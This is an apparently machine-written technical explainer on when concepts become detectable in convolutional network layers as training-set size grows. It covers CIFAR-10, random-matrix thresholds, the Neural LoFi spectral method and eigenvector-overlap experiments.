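# Layerwise emergence of concepts in convolutional networks, and how to detect when a concept has been learned

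## Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 and what it can mean to learn a concept

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images, or other data laid out on a grid, in a sequence of layers. Each layer turns the output of the previous one into a new array of numbers, and the last layer produces an answer, such as "frog". The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps so that its answers better match the labels on a set of example images. It is much harder to establish what the intermediate layers come to contain, and how many images each needs before it contains anything useful, than to check whether the final answer is right. This is partly because the experiments are difficult and partly because "learned" can mean different things.

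### How a convolutional layer works

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer consists of filters (or kernels), each a small block of weights that covers, say, 5 by 5 positions in every channel. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the operation as a sliding window. The filter moves across the image, and at each location the layer multiplies every weight by the input number beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map. Each filter produces one map, and these maps are the channels of the layer's output. Most networks then apply a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

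A convolutional layer needs few weights because it uses the same ones at every location. A 5 by 5 filter over three colour channels has 75 weights, so a layer with 5,000 such filters has 375,000. If the layer instead had a separate weight connecting each number in a 32 by 32 colour image to each number in its output, it would need more than 15 billion weights.

Each map has one value for every position where the filter fits. A 5 by 5 filter fits into a 32 by 32 image at 28 by 28 positions, and adding a border of zeros two pixels wide (padding) brings the output back to 32 by 32. Pooling shrinks the maps by replacing each small block, often 2 by 2, with its largest or average value. This makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image and lets filters in the next layer cover a larger area of it. After one 2 by 2 pooling step, a 5 by 5 filter in the second layer covers 14 by 14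 pixels of the original image. Deeper layers can therefore respond to larger and more complicated patterns, though the arithmetic alone does not show that they do.

A layer's representation of an image is the vector of activations it produces for that image. For a convolutional layer, this vector can be defined in several ways. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) uses a separate vector for each position on the grid, with one number per channel, so each vector describes one patch of the image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced a method for testing concepts that people have words for, combines all positions and channels into one long vector. For very large layers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) suggests pooling each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. With 5,000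 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, the long vector has 5.12 million entries, while each of the other two kinds has 5,000. Results from the three are not directly comparable, so it is worth checking which one a study used.

### CIFAR-10 and the animal-or-vehicle task

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton collected and labelled them from a larger set of 80 million images. The dataset dates from 2009, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, and became a common benchmark for image classification. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colour channels) with one label from ten non-overlapping classes of 6,000 images each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog,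 horse, ship and truck.

Six of the CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles, which gives a simpler task with two answers. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) uses this task for most of its measurements. Its method, Neural LoFi, is a layer-by-layer spectral method that serves as a simplified model of how deep networks learn. The label becomes a single number, for instance +1 for an animal and −1 for a vehicle. The training set has 30,000 animals and 20,000 vehicles, so a program that always answers "animal" is right 60 per cent of the time, and the average label is 0.2. Theory usually assumes labels that average zero, which here means subtracting 0.2 from each.

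The simplification is also useful because the training labels no longer distinguish ships from trucks. After training, we can use the original labels to check whether the network's layers separate the two anyway.

### Directions, variance and overlap

Suppose a layer has only two channels, and four images give the activations below, with each channel's average subtracted. The numbers are invented.

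| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Feature along (0.6, 0.8) | Feature along (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Frog | −10 | −5 | −10 | 5 |
| Ship | 10 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Truck | −2 | −11 | −10 | −5 |

Neither channel separates animals from vehicles. In channel 1, the order from lowest to highest is frog, truck, dog, ship, so no single cut puts the animals on one side. A direction is a unit vector in this space, meaning a fixed mixture of the channels whose squared weights add up to 1. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. For the dog along (−0.8, 0.6), this gives −0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 11 = 5. The resulting number, one per image, is called a feature. Along this direction, both animals get 5 and both vehicles get −5. A mixture of channels can therefore contain information about the task that no single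 channel contains, which is why the search is for directions rather than single units.

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the channels vary separately and together. Its diagonal entries are the average squares of the two channels, here 52 and 73, and its off-diagonal entry is the average of their product, 36. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) derives that, for centred data, the variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without rotating, and the stretching factor, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance along that direction. The eigenvectors here are the two directions in the table, with variances of 100 and 25. The one with the larger eigenvalue is the principal component, the direction along which the data vary most.

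In this example the principal component is useless for the task. The dog and the ship both score 10 on it, and the frog and the truck both score −10. It might represent brightness. Ordinary covariance is computed without labels, so a method that looks for task-relevant directions has to use them at some point.

A linear readout computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cut-off. Weights of −0.8 and 0.6 with a cut-off at zero classify all four images correctly. The last layer of a classifying network is normally a linear readout. A linear probe is a linear readout that a researcher trains separately on a frozen layer.

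Random features are the outputs of filters whose weights are drawn at random and never change. Suppose the draw gives weights of 1 and −1, and the filter is followed by a ReLU. The new feature is then 0 for the dog and the frog, 5 for the ship and 9 for the truck, so it separates the classes without training. Such luck is common in two dimensions, and working out how common requires a measure of agreement between directions.

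That measure is the squared overlap, which is the square of the inner product of two unit vectors. It is 1 if they lie on the same line, 0 if they are perpendicular, and 0.5 if they are at 45 degrees. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) explains that the inner product is squared because an eigenvector has no definite sign; v and −v are equally valid. The lucky draw of (1, −1), scaled to unit length, has a squared overlap of 0.98 with the direction that separates the classes.

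The chance level follows from Pythagoras' theorem. In p dimensions, the squared overlaps of any unit vector with p mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared overlap is 1/p on average. This is one half in the toy example and 1/5,000, or 0.0002, with 5,000 channels. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) likewise gives 1/N for random vectors in N dimensions. Ros (2025) states the same fact geometrically in *High-dimensional random landscapes*, where almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. In 5,000 dimensions the typical angle is more than 89 degrees.

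The average squared overlap of 0.0002 applies only to a single comparison chosen in advance. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) gives the largest overlap that K random directions have with a given one as about √(2 log K / N), so the best of 100 in 5,000 dimensions reaches a squared overlap of roughly 0.0018, nine times the average. More importantly, eigenvectors computed from two batches of photographs are not random vectors, because both batches have the same underlying covariance. A squared overlap far above 0.0002 rules out pure noise, but the shared structure may be something like brightness, with no connection to the task.

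### Three senses in which a concept can emerge

Researchers say that a concept "emerges" in a network, or that a layer "learns" it, when they mean quite different things.

The word "learned" can refer to depth. In one finished network, edges may be easy to read from an early layer and animals only from a late one. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), a work on concept vectors, uses the word this way when it describes simple concepts such as colours and edges as "learned on earlier layers". This describes where the concepts are in the network, and it would be true regardless of the order in which the layers acquired their contents.

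It can also refer to training time. The researcher saves copies of one network during training and checks how many steps it takes for a direction to appear, or whether the early layers settle before the late ones. The set of images stays the same throughout.

The point at which a concept is learned can also be a sample size, the number n of training images. The researcher trains the same architecture separately on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 images, and asks at what n a direction starts to appear at each layer. This is the main question here. If a direction is still missing at n = 500 however long the network trains, 500 images are not enough to find it, at least with that method.

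Evidence about one of these is often taken as evidence about another. A probe that reads "animal" better from the fourth layer than from the first does not show that the fourth layer needed more images. A first layer that settles early in training may still improve the most with extra data. Even careful authors switch between the senses. Dandi and colleagues introduce their account of emergence with the long plateaus and sudden jumps that others have observed during training, then derive a criterion that contains the number of images and not the number of steps. They argue that the two are linked because the matrix they analyse also governs the first steps of training in a simplified setting, but this link would need its own test in an ordinary network.

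Sample size and training time are also easy to confuse in practice. With equal batch sizes, twenty passes through 50,000 images involve a hundred times as many weight updates as twenty passes through 500. Comparing sample sizes at a fixed number of passes therefore also varies the training time.

### Directions and named concepts

A direction is task-relevant if its feature is statistically related to the labels. This relation can be less simple than the one in the table. For example, a feature might average zero for both animals and vehicles, but take large positive and negative values for animals and stay near zero for vehicles. The square of the feature then predicts the label, although a linear readout of the feature does not. Dandi and colleagues search mainly for directions whose squared feature is related to the labels, and they call the directions they find "concepts".

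A named concept instead starts with a property that people have a word for. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, an analyst studying "striped" collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's vector. *FastCAV* (2025), which introduces a faster way to compute such vectors, defines a concept as learned after a layer if the concept's examples are separable from random ones at that layer.

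The two notions overlap only partly. A direction might combine blue backgrounds with straight edges and predict "vehicle" fairly well without corresponding to any word, while a concept that has a name, such as "striped", may be of little help in telling animals from vehicles. So if a task-relevant direction became detectable at 2,000 images, that would not show that the network had learned "wheel" or "fur" by then. Someone would first have to match the direction with labelled examples.

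### Reproducible, readable, used

Three tests help to say what a given experiment has established about a direction.

A direction is *reproducible* if computing it from two different samples of images gives similar results, as measured by squared overlap. Both computations must use the same channels. Channel 17 of one trained network does not correspond to channel 17 of another, so comparisons between separately trained networks need measures that do not depend on how the channels are arranged.

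A property is *readable* from a layer if a linear probe can decode it on images the probe wasn't trained on. Testing on new images is essential because a linear classifier in p dimensions can fit any labels on up to p + 1 points in general position, so 200 training photographs in a space of 5,000 channels will always look separable. A poor score may be due to training either the network or the probe on too few images.

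*Used* means that changing the direction changes the network's output. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, who compare ideas of representation across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, keep this apart from decodability. An internal state can contain relevant information in an easily decodable form and still have no effect on behaviour. Their example of information in an unusable format is the retina, whose signals contain the identity of an object but not in a form that a linear decoder could extract. (Some philosophical accounts ask for more, such as the capacity to misrepresent, a criterion in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).)

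Passing one test does not imply passing another. The principal component in the toy example would reappear in almost any sample because its variance is so large, but it is unrelated to the label. A direction that predicts the label only through its square may be reproducible and used, since later layers can apply the nonlinearity, but a linear probe on the same layer misses it. A concept may also pass different tests at different sample sizes. For example, "animal" could be readable from a layer after 500 training images, through a mixture of many weak cues, while no single direction behind it becomes reproducible until the network has trained on several thousand.

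## Theory: why a direction becomes detectable at a certain sample size

Reproducibility has the most developed theory of the three tests. That theory comes from random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large matrices with random entries. In simple cases, it gives the exact number of images at which an eigenvector computed from data begins to point along a true direction.

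### One direction in noise

The simplest case has no labels. Suppose a layer has p channels whose activations are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, except along one direction, where the variance is 1 + s and s is the strength of the signal. We compute the covariance matrix from n images and compare its top eigenvector with the true direction.

The result depends on s and on the ratio g = p/n. When p and n are both large, the squared overlap is essentially zero as long as s is below √g. Above that point it is

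(1 − g/s²) / (1 + g/s).

This change is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition. It has its name from three mathematicians who analysed the matching change in the largest eigenvalue in 2005. Setting s equal to √g gives the threshold n = p/s². The threshold grows in proportion to the number of channels, and halving the strength quadruples it. For p = 100 it is 400 images at s = 0.5 and 1,600 at s = 0.25:

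| Images n | Squared overlap, s = 0.5 | Squared overlap, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The zeros are exact only in the limit of large p. With 100 channels, chance alone gives an overlap of about 0.01, and the overlap starts to rise slightly before the threshold.

If the direction were known in advance, 400 images would be plenty. The sample variance along one fixed noise direction has a standard error of about √(2/n), or 0.07, so an excess of 0.5 would stand out clearly. But the eigenvector calculation searches all directions in 100 dimensions and picks the one with the largest sample variance, so most of the data is needed to rule out the other directions. With 400 images, some direction has a sample variance of (1 + √g)² = 2.25 by chance, although the true variance of the noise is 1 in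 every direction. A signal with a true variance of 1.5 is undetectable against that. With 1,600 images, the largest sample variance expected from noise alone falls to 1.56, while the top eigenvalue, which is (1 + s)(1 + g/s), is 1.69.

The transition starts at a definite sample size but is gradual. For s = 0.5, the overlap reaches 0.1 at about 470 images, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.9 at 5,800. Counting a direction as learned at 0.9 therefore requires almost six times as many images as counting it at 0.5, so comparisons between layers need to use the same cut-off.

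### Adding the labels: Neural LoFi

Neural LoFi also computes leading eigenvectors, but of a matrix that includes the labels. For each layer, Dandi and colleagues do the following:

1. Average the centred label times the representation over the training images. This gives a single vector, the linear component.
2. Average the label times the outer product of the representation with itself. This gives the label-weighted covariance.
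3. Keep the linear component and the eigenvectors of the label-weighted covariance with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and project the representation onto them.
4. Multiply the resulting features by a random matrix and apply a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The output is the representation for the next layer.

The method fits a linear readout after the last layer and does not use backpropagation, the usual procedure for passing errors from the output back to earlier layers.

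In the earlier four-image example, with labels of +1 for the dog and the frog and −1 for the ship and the truck, the first step gives a linear component of (−4, 3), which is 5 times the separating direction (−0.8, 0.6). The second step gives a label-weighted covariance of zero in every entry, because the truck's and ship's activations are those of the dog and frog, respectively, with the signs reversed. Each pair therefore has equal outer products with opposite labels, which cancel. Neither step gives any weight to the high-variance direction that might represent brightness.

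The label-weighted covariance detects features whose square predicts the label. If the two classes are equally large and such a feature averages zero in both, with a variance of 1.5 for animals and 0.5 for vehicles, then the label times the squared feature averages (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. This average is the direction's label correlation, ρ, and for an eigenvector of the label-weighted covariance it equals the eigenvalue. A value of −0.5 would mean that the feature varies more among vehicles, which is just as informative, so the ranking ignores the sign.

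Without the nonlinear step, the next layer would receive only linear mixtures of the features just selected, which would leave nothing new to detect. The ReLU of a random mixture also contains information about squares and products of those features, so a second-order search in the next layer can detect relations that involve higher powers of the original pixels.

### Why gradient descent does something similar

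Ordinary networks are not trained this way, so we need to connect the theory to gradient descent. A neuron with weights w computes σ(w·z) from the previous layer's representation z. Each step of gradient descent on the squared error changes w in proportion to the average, over images, of a product of four factors: the network's error on the image, the neuron's influence on the output through the later layers, the slope σ′(w·z), and z itself.

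Dandi and colleagues assume that all the initial weights are tiny, and that those of each later layer are much smaller again. The network's output is then almost zero, so its error is almost equal to the label. The neuron's influence, a, is nearly the same for every image. Since w·z is close to zero, the slope is approximately c₀ + c₁(w·z) for two constants c₀ and c₁. With û for the linear component, Ĉ for the label-weighted covariance and η for the step size, the update becomes

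change in w ≈ η a (c₀ û + c₁ Ĉ w).

The second term multiplies w by nearly the same matrix at every step. Over many steps, this would make the component of w along each eigenvector grow or shrink exponentially, at a rate set by the eigenvalue. The sign of a varies between neurons, so eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues grow in some neurons and those with large negative eigenvalues grow in others. Each neuron ends up with a random mixture of the amplified directions because its initial weights are random. The random matrix in step 4 models this mixture.

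The proof covers only a short initial period, in which the weights stay about as small as they were at the start. If their initial size is α, the covariance term moves them by an amount of order α² in that time, which barely changes their direction. The claim that the leading eigenvectors take over is an extrapolation from the form of the update. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU used in the experiments. It assumes that the layers are trained one after another, whereas in ordinary training the later layers also influence what the earlier ones learn.

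A second argument drops the assumption about layers of ever smaller weights. Dandi and colleagues expand the update into terms of increasing polynomial degree and assume that the representation has m effective degrees of freedom. A randomly initialised neuron then typically has a squared overlap of order 1/mᵏ with the label's component of degree k. With m = 50, the overlap is about 1/50 for the first degree and 1/125,000 for the third, so the low-degree terms dominate the average. In a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, they found that the typical squared correlation fell as the degree rose. But the argument assumes that neurons point in random directions, which gradually stops being true during training.

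The link between sample size and training time is more explicit for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. Dandi and colleagues describe gradient descent that learns directions one at a time, in order of their correlation λ with the label, taking time of order log(d)/λ for each in d dimensions. The number of samples required grows as 1/λ². Halving the correlation therefore doubles the training time but quadruples the number of samples. Directions may appear in the same order whether training time or sample size increases, though their spacing differs.

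### Averaging over positions

The convolutional version of Neural LoFi computes the outer product at each position, multiplies it by the label of the whole image, and averages over positions and images. For a layer with 5,000 channels, this gives a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, which has 25 million entries. Treating all positions and channels on a 32 by 32 grid as one vector would give a matrix with about 26 trillion entries.

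The average discards location. A blue patch contributes in the same way whether it is at the top or the bottom of a photograph, and each patch of sky behind a bird counts as evidence about whether the photograph shows an animal. Spatial arrangement affects the result only through the filters of the next random convolution, which combine neighbouring positions.

With 500 images and 1,024 positions per image, there are 512,000 patches but only 500 independent labels. Neighbouring patches also resemble each other. Averaging over positions reduces the noise, but much less than using 1,024 times as many images would. The sample size in the threshold formula below is the number of images.

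### The noise floor and the effective dimension

For any candidate direction, the label correlation computed from n images differs from its true value by chance. The noise floor is the largest such difference over all the candidates still available. Dandi and colleagues predict that a direction emerges when its true label correlation ρ rises clearly above this floor.

The size of the floor follows from the same reasoning as in the case without labels. Along one fixed direction with variance r, the label times the squared feature varies between images by an amount of order r, so its average over n images is off by about r/√n. A search through D independent directions raises the largest error by a factor of about √D. The floor is therefore of order r√(D/n). Setting it equal to ρ and solving for n gives

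n ≈ (r/ρ)² D.

In real layers the directions have very different variances, and most of them are too small to add much noise. The effective dimension replaces the plain count with

D(r) = sum of λ/(λ + r),

where λ runs through the eigenvalues of the ordinary covariance matrix, after removing the directions already found. A direction whose variance is far above r counts as 1, one with variance r counts as a half, and one far below r counts for almost nothing.

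The theorem uses the value of r that maximises r√D(r), where r can be at most the largest remaining variance. Every term in the square of this quantity, r²D(r), increases with r, so the best choice is always the largest remaining variance.

If 100 directions all have variance 1, then r = 1 and D = 50, and a direction with ρ = 0.5 should emerge at around 4 × 50 = 200 images. The BBP formula gave 400 for the same dimension and strength. The two formulas apply to different matrices, so they need not agree exactly, but much of the gap arises because the formula used here counts each direction as a half. If the next direction has ρ = 0.25, removing the first leaves 99 directions and D = 49.5, so the next should emerge at around 16 × 49.5, or about 790 images. Both predictions are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

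Other invented spectra show how much the variances matter. All four rows assume ρ = 0.5:

| Variances in the layer | Largest variance r | D(r) | Predicted n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 directions, all 1 | 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 5,000 directions, all 1 | 1 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 directions: 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | 1 | 8.1 | 32 |
| One direction of 10, 99 of 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 3,800 |

If their variances fall quickly, 5,000 channels can therefore be easier to search than 100 channels of equal variance. But one strong direction, such as brightness, can multiply the predicted sample size by 19 even if it is unrelated to the label. Part of this increase is real, because squared brightness will correlate with the labels by chance in any small sample. The formula also overestimates the sample size needed, because a task-relevant direction perpendicular to brightness may already be detectable as the second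 eigenvector while chance correlation keeps brightness first.

Dandi and colleagues describe one remedy, partial whitening, which rescales the leading directions to similar variances before computing the label-weighted covariance. They motivate it by the next term in the gradient-descent update, which penalises variance. Whitening changes the thresholds, so the point at which a direction emerges depends on such choices.

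The formula also explains why subtle features need so many images. When labels are +1 and −1, a direction's label correlation cannot exceed its variance. If a direction has a variance of 0.05 in a layer where about 100 others have variance 1, its ρ is at most 0.05. It then needs about 20,000 images, even if its activity follows the label perfectly.

Experiments with fully connected versions of Neural LoFi on CIFAR-10 give some indirect support for the idea of a noise floor. Dandi and colleagues found that test error was lowest when they kept an intermediate number of directions. Keeping more added noise, and the best number rose or stayed level as the training set grew.

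### A model in which depth saves data

The calculation so far has covered one layer at a time. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) analyses an artificial task with a known hierarchy, where one can work out what a second layer adds.

The input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The first hidden layer contains d₁ features, each a random quadratic function of the input. The label is a quadratic function of those features, so it is a polynomial of degree four in the input. In the main example d₁ is √d, so there are ten hidden features when d = 100.

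A kernel method, or a readout on fixed random features, cannot use the intermediate step. It needs on the order of d⁴ samples to learn a general polynomial of degree four, or about 100 million here. Tabanelli and colleagues instead compute the label-weighted covariance of all quadratic features of the input, keep its leading eigenvectors, and repeat the procedure on the features those eigenvectors define. Their method needs on the order of d².⁵ samples, or about 100,000.

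The noise-floor argument gives the same exponent. The 100 × 101/2 = 5,050 quadratic features all have the same variance, so the search dimension is of order d². The label depends about equally on ten hidden features, and its correlation with the square of each is of order 1/√10. Dividing the dimension by the square of that correlation gives about 50,000, which is of order d² × √d. A direct search for the whole polynomial would involve about d⁴ candidate terms at once.

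The second step is far cheaper. It searches among ten features, not 5,050, and needs a number of samples of order d₁², or about 100. But it cannot begin until the first step has succeeded. A researcher who varied n would see nothing at either layer up to somewhere near 100,000 samples, and then both layers would start working at about the same point. A layer's own threshold and the sample size at which it becomes useful can thus be very different. Nor does the theory imply that deeper layers need more images in general, since the label correlations and the effective dimension can change in either direction from one layer to the next. (The Random Hierarchy Model, a task built from discrete symbols, allows a more direct test of this question.)

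In Tabanelli and colleagues' simulations with d between 80 and 140, the test error fell and the overlap with the hidden features rose when the number of samples was near the predicted d^2.5. At d = 100 and a million samples, ten eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest. Dandi and colleagues then replaced the hand-built quadratic features with 20,000 to 50,000 random ones, which makes the procedure a case of Neural LoFi, and found the transition at the same scale.

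The proofs cover less than the simulations. They require d₁ to grow more slowly than √d, so the d².⁵ example falls just outside their scope. They also show only that the matrix takes the right values along the true hidden directions. The claim that its leading eigenvectors converge to those directions was a conjecture, though the simulations support it.

### Many directions of decreasing strength

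In that model all the hidden features matter about equally, so they emerge together. Real tasks probably have a few strong features and many weak ones. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the i-th hidden feature a weight aᵢ proportional to 1/i^γ, where a larger γ means a steeper decline. The paper also proves a result about individual eigenvectors, which fills part of the gap left by the conjecture.

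If the hidden features are polynomials of degree q in d inputs, the i-th direction emerges at a sample size n of order d^q/aᵢ². Above this threshold, the eigenvector's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the sample is smaller than the threshold by a factor of any fixed positive power of d, this method does not recover the direction. This failure below the threshold shows that weak directions need larger samples, which an upper bound alone would not establish.

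In one of their simulations, with d = 400, q = 2 and γ = 0.4, there are 20 hidden features. If the unknown constant in the formula is 1, the strongest should emerge at about 750,000 samples and the weakest at about 8.3 million. The directions appeared in order of weight, near the predicted scales, but the steps were smoother than the theory predicts for infinite d. The simulation measured how much of each true direction lay in the span of all the recovered eigenvectors, which is a weaker test than matching the eigenvectors one by one.

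The Davis-Kahan theorem, the standard tool for such proofs, would have given thresholds that are much too high. It limits the error of an eigenvector by the size of the noise divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. With γ = 1, the tenth and eleventh weights are proportional to 0.100 and 0.091. The gap between them is 11 times smaller than the tenth weight, and since the noise falls only as 1/√n, the theorem would require about 120 times as much data. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues instead treat two kinds of error separately. Noise from the thousands of irrelevant directions is large, but it should be compared with the weight rather than the gap. Confusion between the tenth and eleventh directions depends on the gap, but only one entry of the noise matrix connects them, and it is tiny.

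A sequence of such thresholds can produce a smooth learning curve. With γ = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the number of directions recovered and halves the prediction error. (For γ above ½, the proof covers only labels that are a linear function of the last hidden feature.) A smooth test-accuracy curve is therefore not evidence against separate emergence points for individual directions, and accuracy curves cannot be used to locate those points.

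In at least some models, these thresholds come from the task and not just from the use of eigenvectors, so a better algorithm would not find the directions with a sample size of a much smaller order. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala, Loureiro and Maillard, 2026) derives the best rates that any method could achieve in a simpler model with one hidden layer, and shows that a spectral method matches them. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues obtain the same rates with d^q in place of the input dimension.

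### Where the theory may not apply

Second-order statistics miss some relations. Let a, b and c be independent features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the label is the product ab, the direction that adds a and b has a label correlation of 1, and Neural LoFi finds it. If the label is abc, every direction has a label correlation of zero, and so does the linear component. Neural LoFi then finds no direction in the first layer, however many images it gets. Transforming the labels can help in some problems of this kind, but not with two classes, where any transformation only shifts and rescales the labels. Gradient descent that passes over the same data repeatedly may still find such a direction, so a trained network may contain directions that the spectral calculation misses.

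The reliance on second-order statistics also comes partly from the animal-or-vehicle task. Its label is a single number, so the linear component supplies only one direction per layer. Linear correlations alone can supply up to ten directions when each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has its own label, so thresholds from the two-class task may not apply there.

The theorem also treats the previous layers as fixed, and the calculation for the k-th direction removes the true first k − 1 directions before computing the effective dimension. In practice, a network trained on 1,000 images has only noisy estimates of these layers and directions. Errors in the first layer change the space in which the second layer's directions must be found, and the formula does not account for those errors.

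Individual eigenvectors are well defined only when their eigenvalues differ. If two directions have exactly the same label correlation, any rotation of the pair within their plane is equally valid. If the correlations are nearly equal, a new sample may swap or mix the directions. Each direction's overlap with a reference would then be low even if the plane were stable. Dandi and colleagues assume clear gaps between eigenvalues when they prove that the selected features stabilize as the layers get wider.

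The noise estimate also assumes that features rarely take extreme values. A detector for antlers, for example, might be zero for 99 per cent of images and +10 or −10 for the rest. Its variance would be 1, but its average fourth power would be 100, compared with 3 for a Gaussian feature with the same variance. Since the squared noise in a label correlation is proportional to this average, the detector would need about 33 times as many images for the same precision. So two directions with equal variances and label correlations could emerge at very different sample sizes.

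Finally, the formula relies on an upper bound on the noise, with unknown constants and logarithmic factors. It estimates how many images are enough, but outside the solvable models there is no proof that fewer would fail. Dandi and colleagues call the bound "qualitative and not tight", though they report that on CIFAR-10 it tracks the order and approximate scale of the transitions. Computing it requires the true label correlations, which on real data have to be estimated from a much larger sample than the one being studied. The bound may also be looser for one layer than for another, so if it gives 2,000 images for a direction in the first layer and 4,000 for one in the second, the second-layer direction could still emerge first.

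## Eigenvector overlaps measured on subsets of CIFAR-10

Dandi and colleagues tested the threshold formula on real photographs by computing eigenvectors from small random subsets of CIFAR-10 and comparing them with eigenvectors from a much larger sample. They measured how many images it takes for an eigenvector to become reproducible in each of two convolutional layers. The experiment used Neural LoFi, the spectral surrogate, rather than a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, so the results apply to ordinary networks only to the extent that the surrogate resembles them.

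### The convolutional experiment

The task is to tell animals from vehicles. Layer 1 has 5,000 random filters of 5 by 5 pixels, followed by a ReLU. Layer 2 takes as input the features along 100 directions from the label-weighted covariance of layer 1's 5,000 channels. It has another 5,000 random 5 by 5 filters, each with 2,500 weights because it covers 100 channels, and its own label-weighted covariance.

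The settings list no pooling between the layers. Without it, each position in layer 2 depends on 9 by 9 pixels, about 8 per cent of the image, so a direction there can describe a texture or a corner but not the outline of a frog. What Dandi and colleagues call concepts are therefore local patterns at both layers.

The measurement has four steps:

1. Run the whole procedure on 30,000 images and keep the eight leading eigenvectors of each layer as reference eigenvectors.
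2. Draw n images at random, rerun both layers on them, and compute the squared overlap between the i-th eigenvector and the i-th reference eigenvector, for i from 1 to 8.
3. Sort the eight overlaps from largest to smallest.
4. Repeat this for 100 random subsets of the same size and average the largest overlaps, the second-largest overlaps, and so on.

The random filters stay the same throughout because overlaps require matching channels. Dandi and colleagues computed the predicted thresholds from the reference set alone, without fitting them to the curves.

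The results are plots of squared overlap against n, one for each layer. In slides from a talk by Dandi and colleagues, the logarithmic n-axis is marked from 10 to 10,000 images. They report that each curve rises sharply near its predicted threshold and that the curves level off in the predicted order. Their description of the experiment shows the thresholds only as lines on the plots, without numerical values, and does not rank the two layers. It therefore supports the claim that, within each layer, the leading directions become reproducible one after another as n grows, but it does not establish that layer 2 needs more images than layer 1.

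"Sharply" here means sharply on a logarithmic axis. In the earlier example of a single direction in noise, the overlap rose from 0.1 at 470 images to 0.9 at 5,800. On a logarithmic axis from 10 to 10,000, that rise would take up about a third of the width.

An average over 100 subsets can also hide differences between them. A value of 0.5 could mean that every subset gives an eigenvector at 45 degrees to the reference, or that half the subsets give the reference direction exactly and the other half give a direction orthogonal to it. The error bands do not help much in telling these cases apart, because they show the standard error of the average, which for 100 subsets is a tenth of the standard deviation across subsets. In the second case, the band would extend only 0.05 on either side of the average.

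Dandi and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test because CIFAR-10 was not designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions. They say that the prediction should be read as how the threshold scales with the effective dimension and the gaps between eigenvalues, not as an absolute number of images. Since the formula may also be less accurate for one layer than for the other, the predicted thresholds cannot show which layer comes first.

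### The fully connected version

Dandi and colleagues ran the same test on a fully connected network, where every feature can depend on the whole image. They tracked six eigenvectors per layer and did not sort the overlaps, so each curve follows one reference eigenvector, identified by its rank. The overlaps again rose near the predicted thresholds.

This version tests the predicted order better, but it is still an easy test. The eigenvectors are numbered by the size of their label correlation ρ, and almost any theory would predict that eigenvectors with stronger correlations need fewer images. A simple rule with a threshold proportional to 1/ρ² would often give the same order without using an effective dimension. A stricter test would use directions that the two rules order differently.

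Predicted thresholds do not always rise with rank. Suppose one direction has variance 10 and label correlation 1, while 99 others have variance 1, and the highest label correlation among them is 0.5. The formula gives about 950 images for the high-variance direction. Removing that direction lowers the noise floor, so the formula gives only about 200 images for the next one, although its label correlation is half as large.

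The paper is inconsistent about some of the settings. An appendix describes the reference set as the full training set of 60,000 images, but the detailed list of settings gives 60,000 for the fully connected version and 30,000 for the convolutional one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a reference set of 60,000 must include the test images. This is not a problem for measuring overlap, which doesn't use test accuracy, but the size of the reference set affects how to interpret the right-hand end of the curves. The paper also gives the number of layers as two in one place and three in another, and its text mentions eight leading eigenvectors, but the fully connected version tracked six.

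### Eigenvalues leaving the bulk

The theory also predicts a change in the eigenvalues, which one can look for without reference eigenvectors. When n is small, the eigenvalues of the label-weighted covariance should form a continuous bulk, produced mostly by noise. As n grows, the bulk should shrink and leave the eigenvalues of task-relevant directions outside it.

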